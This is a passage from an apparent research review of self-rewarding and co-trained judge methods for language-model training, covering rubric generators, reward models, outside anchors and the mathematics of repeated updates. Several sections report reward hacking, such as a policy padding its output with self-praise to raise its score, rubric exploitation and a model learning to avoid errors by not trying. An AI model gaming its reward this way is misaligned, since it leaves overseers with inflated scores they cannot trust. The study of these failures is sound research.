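Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, likewise compared a trained reward model with an untrained one. Their reward model labels each step of an attempt +1 or −1. The policy's reward for a step is the outcome of the whole attempt, also +1 or −1, plus the average of three such labels for that step. For each label, the reward model receives that total multiplied by the label. Suppose an attempt fails and the labels for one step are +1, +1 and −1. The total is −1 + 1/3, or −0.67, so the reward model receives −0.67 for each positive label and +0.67 for the negative one. The average label can never outweigh the outcome, so the reward model can't get a positive reward for labels that agree with each other but contradict the outcome.

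Training the reward model raised the policy's accuracy on familiar tasks from 48.3% to 49.6% in OSWorld, where the policy operates a computer, and from 51.1% to 55.6% in ALFWorld. On LiveBench, a programming test, the reward model writes unit tests. The share of correct unit tests rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. The policy was already getting most of what it needed from the actual outcomes, so a much better judge added little.

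### Criteria for the latest answers

Staleness gets a more direct test in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which starts from a simple observation about scores. Suppose a policy chooses among several answers with probabilities αᵢ, and the judge gives them scores Eᵢ. The expected score is Σ αᵢEᵢ, so moving a small amount of probability ε from answer j to answer i changes it by

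ε(Eᵢ − Eⱼ).

Equal scores therefore provide no training signal for favoring either answer, which is the stagnation problem again. This happens as more of the policy's answers satisfy general criteria such as clarity. It explains why a judge can stop being useful, but it doesn't show that the judge has to keep changing, because a fixed judge that made finer distinctions would also solve the problem.

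In DynamicRubric, a generator reads the question and eight candidate answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A frozen verifier then applies the criteria to each answer. The generator is rewarded for criteria that split the candidates. If a share v of the candidates pass a criterion, that criterion contributes v(1 − v) to the reward, which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.11 when seven of eight pass and 0 when all pass.

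Reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged, even though the worst answers would then look best. The generator therefore earns a second reward when its criteria reproduce rankings from outside the model. These come from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt.

In one example, two answers estimated the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence, and the worse one assumed that the storm turned at 0.1 radians per second, or about once a minute. The untrained generator's criteria covered only things like a correct formula and step-by-step reasoning, and both answers scored 15. The trained generator's criteria covered how the answer had obtained its mass, radius and speed of rotation, and the better answer won by 53 to 24. One of the published criteria requires a mass and radius typical of hurricanes, but none checks whether the speed of rotation is plausible,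 which was the worse answer's error.

To test staleness, the researchers trained a generator on the answers of an untrained Qwen3-8B policy and used it to train that policy. They then trained one copy of the generator further on the old policy's answers and another on the new policy's. Training on the new answers produced larger gains on preference benchmarks, while further training on the old ones sometimes made the generator worse. Both copies started from the same generator, so the difference probably comes from the answers and not from extra training. This is the best evidence that a judge should see what the current policy writes.

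The researchers also trained the new policy further, using either the previous generator or the one updated on the policy's answers. The updated generator gave larger gains on all four tests of open-ended writing and conversation. This comparison is harder to interpret because the updated generator had also had more training. To control for that, the researchers would have needed to train a policy with the generator that had the extra training on old answers.

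### Starting with the final scoring system

If an early judge's only problem is that it isn't good enough yet, using the final judge from the beginning should work at least as well as letting the judge develop. *EvoRS* tested this with a scoring system that changes during training. The policy is Qwen3-4B, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model scores its answers. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their rewards, and can propose changes to the criteria, how scores are produced or how they are combined. The method tests each proposal on the same recent answers and keeps the existing system if none is an improvement.

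The researchers took the scoring system from the end of such a run and trained a new policy with it from the start. Three other language models graded the results on WritingBench, a writing test, and CoSER, a role-playing test.

| Scoring during training | WritingBench | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.894 | 60.909 |
| Final system throughout | 56.308 | 60.573 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.593 | 61.155 |
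| Whole system changes | 57.001 | 65.676 |

On CoSER, the final system did not help a policy that used it from the start of training, even though it came from the most successful run. It had developed to correct the mistakes of a later policy, and an untrained policy makes different ones. The best judge may therefore depend on the stage of training, which is a reason not to freeze even a very good one. On WritingBench, the difference was only 0.7 points.

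Changing only the criteria did not bring most of the benefit on either test. In one example from the paper, a response that invents statistics can still score high after a criterion against unsupported statistics is added, while a separate penalty would lower its score. Some caution is warranted about the size of the CoSER result, because smaller changes to the method also had large effects. For instance, removing the record of earlier revisions lowered the score by 3.3 points.

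The scoring model was not derived from the policy, and its weights never changed. EvoRS therefore supports changing the standard during training, but it doesn't show that a self-judge can make those changes.

### How closely the judge has to follow

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. One Qwen3-8B model both answers questions and writes the grading criteria, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies them. By default, training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 steps for the criteria writer.

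The criteria writer learns from pairs of answers that no person or outside model has ranked. It gets a higher reward when its criteria make the judge score the preferred answer well above the other. In the main version, the preferred answer comes from the current policy and the other from the policy 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the policy has improved.

The policy averaged 69.3% across twelve tests. Li and colleagues then varied how often the two roles alternate and how far apart the paired answers are.

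| Setting | Values tried | Average policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before switching roles | 2, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 67.9, 68.5, 68.6, 69.3, 68.7 |
| Gap between paired answers, in steps | 5–20, 20–100, 100–300 | 68.6, 69.3, 68.9 |

Neither setting changed the score by more than 1.4 points. The runs lasted 500 policy steps. At K = 100, the policy trained for 100 steps at a time with criteria writing unchanged, and it scored higher than with a switch every two steps. If a judge went stale quickly, the longer delay should have lowered the score.

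Li and colleagues also trained the criteria writer first and then froze it while the policy trained. This gave 68.0% or 68.3%, depending on how they built the pairs. Training both together gave 68.6% with either way of building pairs, a gain of 0.3 to 0.6 points. The gain is about one point when joint training pairs current answers with older ones, which the frozen runs could not do because the policy didn't change while the criteria writer trained.

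That is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the policy's score to 66.5%, while a 14-billion-parameter one gave 69.0%. There is no obvious reason for a medium-sized judge to be the worst, so differences of a point or two between single runs may mean very little.

The full method also beat a version with an untrained criteria writer, which scored 67.5%. The whole gain came from the two programming tests, and the full method's average on the other ten was slightly lower. On AlpacaEval, the suite's only test of open-ended answers, the policy scored 42.2% with the trained criteria writer and 45.9% with the untrained one. The changing standard therefore did worse on open-ended answers, where self-rewarding is most attractive because there is no answer key.

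Using a separate model for each role gave 69.3%, the same as using a shared model. Sharing weights is therefore not always harmful, even though Batjargal and Tomuro found drift with a shared adapter.

### When the policy and the judge drift together

The main objection to a co-trained judge is that it may adopt the policy's faults, such as padding, so that scores keep rising while the answers get worse. To detect this, researchers need to check the current judge's verdicts on the current policy's answers in a way that neither model influences.

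| Study | Outside signal during training | Check on the part that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human rankings for the seed examples, Claude 2 for stopping | Human rankings of human-written answers |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The same seed examples | Human rankings of human-written answers, GPT-4 on the original model's answers |
| ECHO | Scores from the environment | Whether advice raised those scores, early and late in training |
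| RLAnything | Task outcomes | Accuracy on steps and outcomes |
| DynamicRubric | Ranked answers from Nectar | Preference benchmarks |
| *EvoRS* | GPT-5.4 and a separate scoring model | Blind rankings of the policy's answers during training |
| EvoLM | None, apart from a separate frozen judge | Preference benchmarks and experts' grading criteria |

ECHO and RLAnything are the best protected against drift, because a critic or reward model that drifted would lose reward. These models could still drift towards errors in the environment's scoring, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. These studies support co-training where a program can score the result, which is also where a self-judge is least needed.

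*EvoRS* made the most relevant check for open-ended answers. Rankers who did not see the rewards ordered the policy's answers to the same prompt, and EvoRS's changing scores agreed with their rankings better than other methods' scores did at most points in training. The researchers also counted known tricks for earning reward, using categories hidden from GPT-5.4. On writing tasks, these tricks appeared in 7.7% of answers before training, 6.5% after training with EvoRS, and 13.8% after training with one fixed set of criteria. These results are good evidence against joint drift, though they are less surprising because an outside model did the scoring.

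EvoLM has the weakest protection during training. Its main version always treats newer answers as better, so if the policy began to pad its answers, the criteria writer would earn reward for criteria that favour padding. It also tends to write the expected result into the criteria. In one mathematics problem, the criterion that the area should be 144 carried 80% of the weight. This makes grading easy for a small judge, but if the model gets the answer wrong, it can write that wrong answer into the criteria used to grade it.

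Li and colleagues did check the criteria written after training against experts' criteria for medical and research questions. The two sets of criteria ranked 58.4% of answer pairs the same way in HealthBench, compared with 53.0% for the untrained criteria writer, and 59.3% in ResearchQA, compared with 57.2%. The criteria had therefore not drifted away from expert judgement overall. But the answers came from other models, so the test could not show whether the criteria had become too lenient towards patterns typical of the policy's answers.

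The studies that change the whole judge have the same gap. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had people check the judge's grades for answers from the latest policy. In the second study, agreement fell after round 2 even in the easier test on human-written answers, a drop that a developer looking only at the win rate would have missed.

All the 2026 methods for open-ended answers freeze the weights of the model that applies the criteria. This fits SERPO's result, where changing the criteria helped and training the judge did not. So far, the evidence for changing the criteria is considerably better than the evidence for updating a self-judge's weights without an outside signal.

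DynamicRubric has had the largest test with real users. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, compared a model trained with DynamicRubric against its previous search assistant, then switched all its traffic to the new model. The researchers report more searches, more time spent and more positive reactions, but give no figures. People evidently liked the answers, but a persuasive wrong answer can also increase time spent and positive reactions.

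## The case for relying on outside evidence

A fourth view is that the choice between freezing, slowly updating and co-training the judge is secondary, because no update schedule adds information about what is correct. A self-judge has only the model's own weights and the text it is given. If the model has learned a wrong formula, a frozen copy, a lagging copy and the current policy will probably all accept answers that use it, until those answers are checked with an answer key, a program run or a person. Target networks don't need to supply this kind of evidence, because every Q-learning target includes a reward from the environment.

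On this view, self-training can still work. Models can often produce better answers than their first ones, and a self-judge can help them do so. Training on majority votes, for example, raised accuracy on competition problems before it collapsed. But the gains are limited to what the model could have worked out by itself, and nothing inside the training loop shows when they have stopped.

### A judge that solves the problem first

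Zhou tested a judge whose verdict does not depend on how convincing the answer looks. The policy, Gemma-3-12B, worked on grade-school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, it judged its own answers. In the other, Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the policy's response, and the response passed only if its final answer matched Qwen3-4B's. Neither judge had an answer key. The table shows results on 256 held-out questions before and after training.

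| Run | Self-judge: share accepted | Self-judge: accuracy | Separate solver: share accepted | Separate solver: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.246 → 0.211 | 0.242 → 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.246 → 0.258 | 0.242 → 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.246 → 0.231 | 0.242 → 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | – | – |
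| 5 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | – | – |

With the self-judge, the share of accepted answers jumped in three of the five runs, while accuracy hardly moved. A developer who tried the loop only once could easily have missed the problem, because the other two runs showed no jump. With the separate solver, the share of accepted answers stayed within one question of the true accuracy.

The gap between the two numbers has a simple form. If A is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

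share accepted − A = (1 − A)f − Am.

In Zhou's earlier runs with a Qwen policy, A was about 0.20. The self-judge ended with f at about 0.91 and m at about 0.04, which gives a gap of 0.72. When the same model instead solved the problems without seeing the answers, f was about 0.01 and m about 0.03, so the gap almost vanished. A judge that solves the problems this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so f can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

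Zhou found that the answer did not need to be hidden from the judge if the judge had to write down its own answer first. With that requirement, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result.

This is weaker support for outside evidence than it appears, because in the Qwen runs the check came from the same model as the policy and only had to be independent of the answer. The solver was also right on 93% of the problems, while the policy, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed, was right on about 20%. A judge in an ordinary loop would not have such a large lead over the policy. On programming problems, writing a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

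The solver did not make the policy better at mathematics either. Accuracy fell in two of the three Gemma runs and rose slightly in the third. Directly rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.03 in the Qwen runs, so such short training probably would not have improved accuracy much under any judge.

The update schedule still matters for this kind of check, as majority voting shows. The votes are also solutions that the model produces without judging a particular answer, but when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own current votes, it ended up answering "1" to everything. A solver that changes with the policy can pick up the policy's mistakes, and its solutions will then match the policy's wrong answers.

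### What the experiment says about freezing

Zhou does not specify whether the model judged with its original or updated weights after the first round. This may make no difference to the results in the table, because the starting figures come from the untrained model and the later ones appear to follow a single update. If so, the untrained model labelled all the training pairs for that update, whichever weights the model used in later rounds.

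In two other results, the judge clearly stayed fixed. The frozen copy of the original Qwen judge accepted more wrong answers after training than before, and a Qwen policy trained against a separate Llama judge still ended with a gap of 0.40. Freezing the judge is therefore not enough to prevent the failure. The experiment does not test whether freezing the judge makes the failure less likely than updating it would.

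In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks with procedural rules, and penalised each step that broke a rule. They compared penalties from a program, from the current policy acting as critic, and from a frozen copy of the model.

| Source of the penalties | Violations per episode | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Current policy | 0.94 | 0.00 |
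| Frozen copy | 0.93 | 0.00 |

Both critics caught every violation, but about 6% of the steps they flagged were not violations. Li and Shi conclude that these false alarms, rather than changes in the judge, caused the failure, because freezing the judge made no difference.

The result fits the fourth position very well, but the experiment is small. The 0.33 has a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, so one run must have completed nearly every task and the other two almost none. The models with self-critics also learned so little that the current critic may have remained close to the frozen one, as in Stranges and Yang's comparison. Showing that the false alarms were responsible would require a run in which the program made the same share of them.

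### Refitting the judge on fresh labels

Developers can also collect outside evidence repeatedly. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, they refit the reward model each round to fresh human labels for the latest policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each round added gold labels for answers to 1,000 instructions.

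A policy trained with only the first round's reward model ended with a negative gold score if it moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had a positive gold score at the same distance. The difference between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also shrank, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

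Fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest labels was enough to avoid the collapse. The reward model fitted to only the latest labels had no more labels than the first one, so much of its advantage must have come from training on newer answers.

Wolf and colleagues also averaged the weights of all the reward models so far, which produces something like a slowly updated judge. This did no better overall than using the newest reward model alone. Averaging the models' scores didn't help much either, except with the larger reward models, where it did nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Smoothing the judge added little once new labels were available, as we would expect if the information in those labels matters more than the judge's update schedule.

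The policy's starting point in each round strongly affected the results. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, even though their judge kept improving. They did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady progress but didn't catch up with a full restart.

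Yuan and colleagues' loop continues from the last round's policy, so it lacks this protection. However, restarting discards whatever the policy learned, so only the improvement in the judge carries over to the next round. The experiment is also far from a self-rewarding loop in other ways. Its models are very small, its judge shares no weights with the policy, and its gold model defines what counts as correct, whereas human labellers make mistakes.

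### When the better answers share a bias

A preference label records which answer is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created a case where this matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content.

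Training with either DPO or reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters would have caused much the same problem. In a survey, 36.05% of pairs had the word only in the preferred answer, compared with 1.31% that had it only in the rejected one.

Hahm and colleagues then tried the remedy that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting from the initial model each time. The bias grew about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it. By then most of the added pairs mentioned "AI" in both answers, so the word no longer predicted which answer would win. But answer quality improved more slowly in the fifth round.

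The starting model was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit. When they made the biased answers no better than the others, the bias did not grow. Still, the experiment shows that accurate outside labels can strengthen an unwanted habit for several rounds. A separate check for the habit would be more useful than more labels of the same kind, but someone has to notice the habit first.

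### Self-judging with an outside anchor

Several recent systems keep the self-judge but also use some outside evidence. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on three kinds of task. For mathematics and programming, a program checks the answer. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and scores them itself, and those scores become the rewards. The third task teaches the model to judge by having it rank sets of answers that people or other AI models have already ranked. The reward for this task is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs the model orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so five right and one wrong give a reward of 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the model trains on the ranked answers and checkable problems, and then it starts to grade itself.

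Lu and colleagues tested the judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.22. Training on checkable problems and self-graded instructions raised the score only to 62.39, while training on checkable problems and ranked answers raised it to 85.15. The second run used no self-graded instructions, so the outside rankings, rather than practice at self-grading, made the judge good.

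Self-grading helped the policy, which scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval with the self-graded instructions and 31.43 without them. Training with a frozen, separately trained reward model gave 42.24. Lu and colleagues attribute URPO's lead to a judge that improves along with the policy, but that judge had also been trained on mathematics and programming, and the frozen one had not. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

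The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar mixture at a much larger scale. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that learns from both checkable rewards and its own critiques. The critiques cover tasks without a checkable result, and Kimi's account of the model gives research reports as an example. According to Aakash Kumar Nain's notes on the technical report, the critic first learns from preference data, then compares answers in pairs against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps training on the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks. The judge changes with the policy, but the checkable tasks should help keep it accurate. The design depends on skill at judging mathematics or code carrying over to judging prose.

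*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) avoids much of that leap by training the critic on the task where it will be used. The critic reads a web page's requirements and source code and must identify which requirements the page fails, without running it. During training, a browser runs the page and supplies the correct verdicts. Once the critic is reliable, it also earns rewards when its advice leads to a better page.

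Outside evidence can make up a small share of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal command will output. A language model, which the report does not identify as a copy of the policy, scores each prediction on five criteria. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The researchers weight the language model's score and the program's check 9 to 1, and call the program's share an objective anchor.

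The researchers had seen the policy add praise for its own output to raise its score. If the ratio is a weighting of the scores, which run up to 25, the program adds 2.5 points for a correct prediction. That can decide between two predictions that the judge rates about equally, but it can't outweigh a large error by the judge. The researchers also narrowed the judge's instructions and separated the prediction from the surrounding text, so it is hard to know how much of the protection came from the anchor.

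### Where no answer key exists

One objection to relying on outside evidence is that it is scarcest where developers most want a self-judge. No program can replace the judge for essays or medical advice, and human labels are slow and expensive.

Checking only part of an agent's behaviour can sometimes help. Li and Shi penalised destructive commands in terminal tasks, which a program can detect even when it can't measure the agent's progress. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, with no clear change in the share of tasks completed. But a penalty needs a separate reward for doing the task. When Li and Shi used penalties alone on theorem proving, the model learned to avoid errors by not trying.

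Such rules are not enough in airline customer service, because the agent has to work out which permissible change the customer wants, and a rule that captured this would have to specify the whole task. Among conversations that broke no rule, the self-critic predicted failures better than the available rules did, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.63 compared with 0.23. But when Li and Shi used its verdicts as the reward, average task performance fell from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 iterations, while training on the actual outcomes raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. A self-critic may therefore be more useful for choosing which answers people should check than for training the policy directly.

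Written criteria are another substitute for an answer key, but they have limits too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced exploitation in medical and science tasks but did not end it. Even with a stronger judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A list of points to cover rewards an answer for including them, but may do little to penalise false statements elsewhere. The reference scores came from a panel of models that the researchers had calibrated against experts, so the judge and the panel may have missed some of the same errors.

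Even where answer keys exist, they can leave errors undetected. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Running a program likewise provides evidence only about what the program tests, and the policy can still go wrong on anything it doesn't test.

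The reply therefore limits how far developers can replace the self-judge, but it is a weaker objection to checking it. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using correct answers for 1% of the problems. For essays, a small sample of human ratings might also help developers find one, by showing when the judge's scores rise and people's ratings do not. The ratings would have to cover the policy's latest answers, since Wolf and colleagues' first reward model failed on the kind of answer that appeared only after training had begun.

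## Does the lesson of target networks carry over to judges?

A slowly updated judge lags behind the policy much as a target network lags behind the network it helps train. But reinforcement learning combines this delay with a reward from the environment and a discount on the agent's own estimates, and a self-rewarding loop may have neither.

### Matching the parts

| Q-learning with a target network | Self-rewarding training | Where the match fails |
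|---|---|---|
| Target weights | Judge weights | Target weights always get a refresh in the end, while a frozen judge never changes |
| Environment reward | Outside signal | Every Q-learning target contains the reward, while a self-judge's score may contain no outside signal |
| Discount γ | Pull of the reference policy | γ is below 1 by design, while a weak pull lets the judge's influence grow |
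| Regression | Preference training | Regression stops at its target, while DPO can keep widening the gap between two answers |

Because of the first mismatch, the success of target networks is evidence for delayed updating but has little bearing on permanently frozen judges. A DQN whose target weights stayed at their starting values would learn the next reward plus a discounted guess from an untrained network, and nothing about rewards further ahead, so developers never freeze a target network for good. A judge, however, can be useful from the start because the model already has some idea of what a good answer looks like.

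The missing reward matters more. In the analysis by Fellows and colleagues, the number of steps between copies to the target network doesn't change the weights at which the expected update is zero. A delay can therefore affect whether training reaches a solution, but it doesn't change the solution. When the values are stored in a table, there is only one solution, and the rewards determine it.

A judge that favours answers the policy is already likely to give has no such anchor. The training loop can settle on a policy that always gives the right answer or one that always gives the same wrong answer, depending on where it starts.

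Preference training also has no natural stopping point. Even if the judge's verdict stays the same, the DPO loss for a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5.

### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* comes closest to giving self-judges a convergence theorem like those for target networks. It rewards an answer with its log-probability under the current policy, r(x,y) = log πₜ(y|x). In each round the model samples n pairs of its own answers, and training fits the next policy by regression, so that

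β log( π(y|x) / πₜ(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / πₜ(y′|x) )

comes as close as possible to the reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′). This version of preference training does have a finite target. The last round's policy is both the judge and the reference.

The central quantity is the policy condition number, which measures how unsure the model is of its own favourite answers. If y*ₜ(x) is the most probable answer to prompt x after round t, then

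κₜ = E[ 1 / πₜ(y*ₜ(x)|x) ],

averaged over prompts. If the favourite has probability 0.5 on every prompt, κ is 2. If it has 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, κ is 51. Long answers push κ much higher. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000.

The first theorem concerns a single round. It proves that there are hard cases in which, whatever the algorithm, the new model gives its own favourite a probability of at most 1/2 on a share of prompts of at least the order of

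√( κ₀ log|Π| / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. If κ₀ is about as large as n, this share doesn't shrink towards zero. The threshold of 1/2 matters because of greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step. Suppose one answer starting with A has probability 0.4 and two answers starting with B have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding picks B and misses the most probable answer. That can't happen to an answer with a probability above 1/2.

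The second theorem covers T rounds. With high probability,

P[ π_T(y*_T(x)|x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ ( 1 / (mδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

where ≲ hides constants and logarithms. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and m is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that the available policies include the exact solution to the training objective, and that β is at most of the order of 1/√n.

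The bound in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives much weaker support for iteration than its exponential rate suggests. The paper concludes that the effect of a poor start fades exponentially, because the term with κ₀ shrinks as T grows. But the definition of c includes the initial model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore no larger than the constant term after just one round, and further rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

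The bound is also useful only with a great deal of data. For the 100-token answer above, with a favourite 1.5 times as likely as the runner-up and δ = 0.1, and ignoring the hidden factors, n must exceed about 23 million before the bound falls below 1 and rules anything out. Each of Yuan and colleagues' two rounds produced fewer than 7,000 pairs.

Most importantly, the theorem is about confidence and internal consistency, not correctness. The proof measures performance by the log-probability that the earlier model gives to the new model's answers, so a model that has become certain of an answer satisfies the guarantee equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

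### What repeated updates do to a wrong answer

The log-probability reward makes it possible to calculate what each update schedule does in an idealised model that treats every prompt separately, assumes that each round reaches the exact optimum, and ignores sampling noise.

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimum of each round is proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr), where η = 1/β. If r is the judge's log-probability, exp(ηr) is simply the judge's probability raised to the power η. Every policy in the loop is therefore the initial policy π₀ raised to some power and rescaled to sum to 1. The powers follow

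new power = reference's power + η × judge's power.

Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 60% and the right one with 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. Raising the probabilities to the power a changes the odds to 1.5ᵃ to 1. The table uses η = 1, and its moving-average judge averages log-probabilities rather than weights, keeping 90% of the old value each round.

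| Judge | Reference policy | Power after t rounds | Power after 5 rounds | Wrong answer after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Last round's policy | 2ᵗ | 32 | 99.9998% |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.9 | Last round's policy | grows by about 32% a round in the long run | 8.06 | 96.3% |
| Frozen | Last round's policy | 1 + t | 6 | 91.9% |
| Current policy | Frozen | 1 + t | 6 | 91.9% |
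| Frozen | Frozen | 2 | 2 | 69.2% |

The moving average slows the growth but doesn't stop it, as in the two-state example. Freezing the judge makes the growth linear instead of exponential, but the wrong answer still approaches 100% because each round applies the same verdict again from a new starting point. At η = 1, only freezing both the judge and the reference stops the growth.

If the reference is frozen and the judge is the current policy, the power a settles where

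a = 1 + ηa.

This has the form of the value equation for an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with η in place of the discount γ. For η below 1, the power converges to 1/(1 − η), which is 2 at η = 0.5 and 20 at η = 0.95. For η of 1 or more, it grows without limit. The 1 here represents the initial model's own preference, which the frozen reference feeds back in every round, rather than a real reward.

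Which part to freeze first depends on η. At η = 0.5, a frozen reference with a current judge never takes the power above 2, while a frozen judge with a moving reference reaches 3.5 after five rounds and continues to rise. At η = 2 the order reverses, and after five rounds the power is 63 with the frozen reference and 11 with the frozen judge. A common DPO setting of β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 10, which favours freezing the judge, though real training usually stops well short of the exact optimum. The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* applies only at a far larger η. With 10,000 samples, β has to be around 0.01 or less, and one exact round then raises the policy to about the 101st power, so a slower schedule would make almost no difference.

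The same sharpening helps when the favoured answer is right. A right answer that starts at 60% also reaches 99.9998% after five rounds with a current judge and a moving reference. If the model splits 60–40 on every question and favours the right answer on 70% of them, its accuracy rises from 54% towards 70%. If it favours the right answer on only 30%, its accuracy falls from 46% towards 30%.

### Adding a real reward

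Q-learning always has a reward from the environment, and the stylised model can include one too. The reward is then the judge's log-probability plus a bonus b for the right answer. The table shows the wrong answer's share after five rounds, again starting from 60% with η = 1.

| Judge | Reference policy | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Last round's policy | 97.5% | 7.4% |
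| Frozen | Last round's policy | 71.8% | 48.3% |
| Frozen | Frozen | 62.5% | 57.7% |

With a moving reference, the right answer eventually wins if b exceeds log 1.5, or about 0.41, whether the judge is frozen or current. The outside signal determines which answer wins, and the judge's schedule affects only the speed. Training reaches either outcome faster with a current judge.

Freezing both parts has a drawback here too. It limits how far the error can grow, but a frozen reference also restrains corrections, so the bonus needed to overturn the error rises to about 0.81.

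### What happens to single problems

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran an experiment close to the stylised model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one problem at a time, and rewarded it with the average log-probability of the tokens in its own answers. On 22 problems, training only made the model's initial answer more likely, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

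He et al. also prove a version of the result for majority voting. If the most common answer never changes, the policy ends up giving only that answer. Each complete update multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β), so at β = 1 a 60% majority becomes about 80% after one update. For partial updates, they assume that the majority's share rises at every step, but this assumption alone doesn't rule out the share leveling off below 100%.

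The majority vote must have changed during Shafayat and colleagues' runs, because training collapsed with votes from the current policy but stayed stable with votes stored before training. If the majority had stayed the same, both sets of votes would have given the same labels, and freezing the judge would have made no difference.

Larger experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. On about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then fell under all five self-generated rewards they tried, and even the most stable settings collapsed after around 1,000 steps. If training only sharpened the model's initial preferences, any accuracy gained this way would level off rather than fall.

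Some of the damage came from shortcuts in the reward itself. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers shorter, because each extra token lowers that probability. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* assumes that all answers have the same length, which rules out the first shortcut.

The stylised model also leaves out how training on one problem affects others. He and colleagues trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the language model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. In another run, they trained on 32 problems where nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on two mathematics contests still improved without a collapse. Runs on random sets of 32 or 128 problems were also stable, but runs on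 512 or more were not. The policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32, which suggests that the collapse comes from changes that many problems share.

A self-judge can also do more than repeat the policy's preferences. He et al. had a model check its own solutions to puzzles that require combining a few numbers to reach a target number. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, and the policy kept improving. Checking the arithmetic is easier than finding the combination, so the model's verdicts can correct its policy. This judge therefore falls somewhere between a log-probability reward and an outside signal.

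### Moving the reference when the labels come from outside

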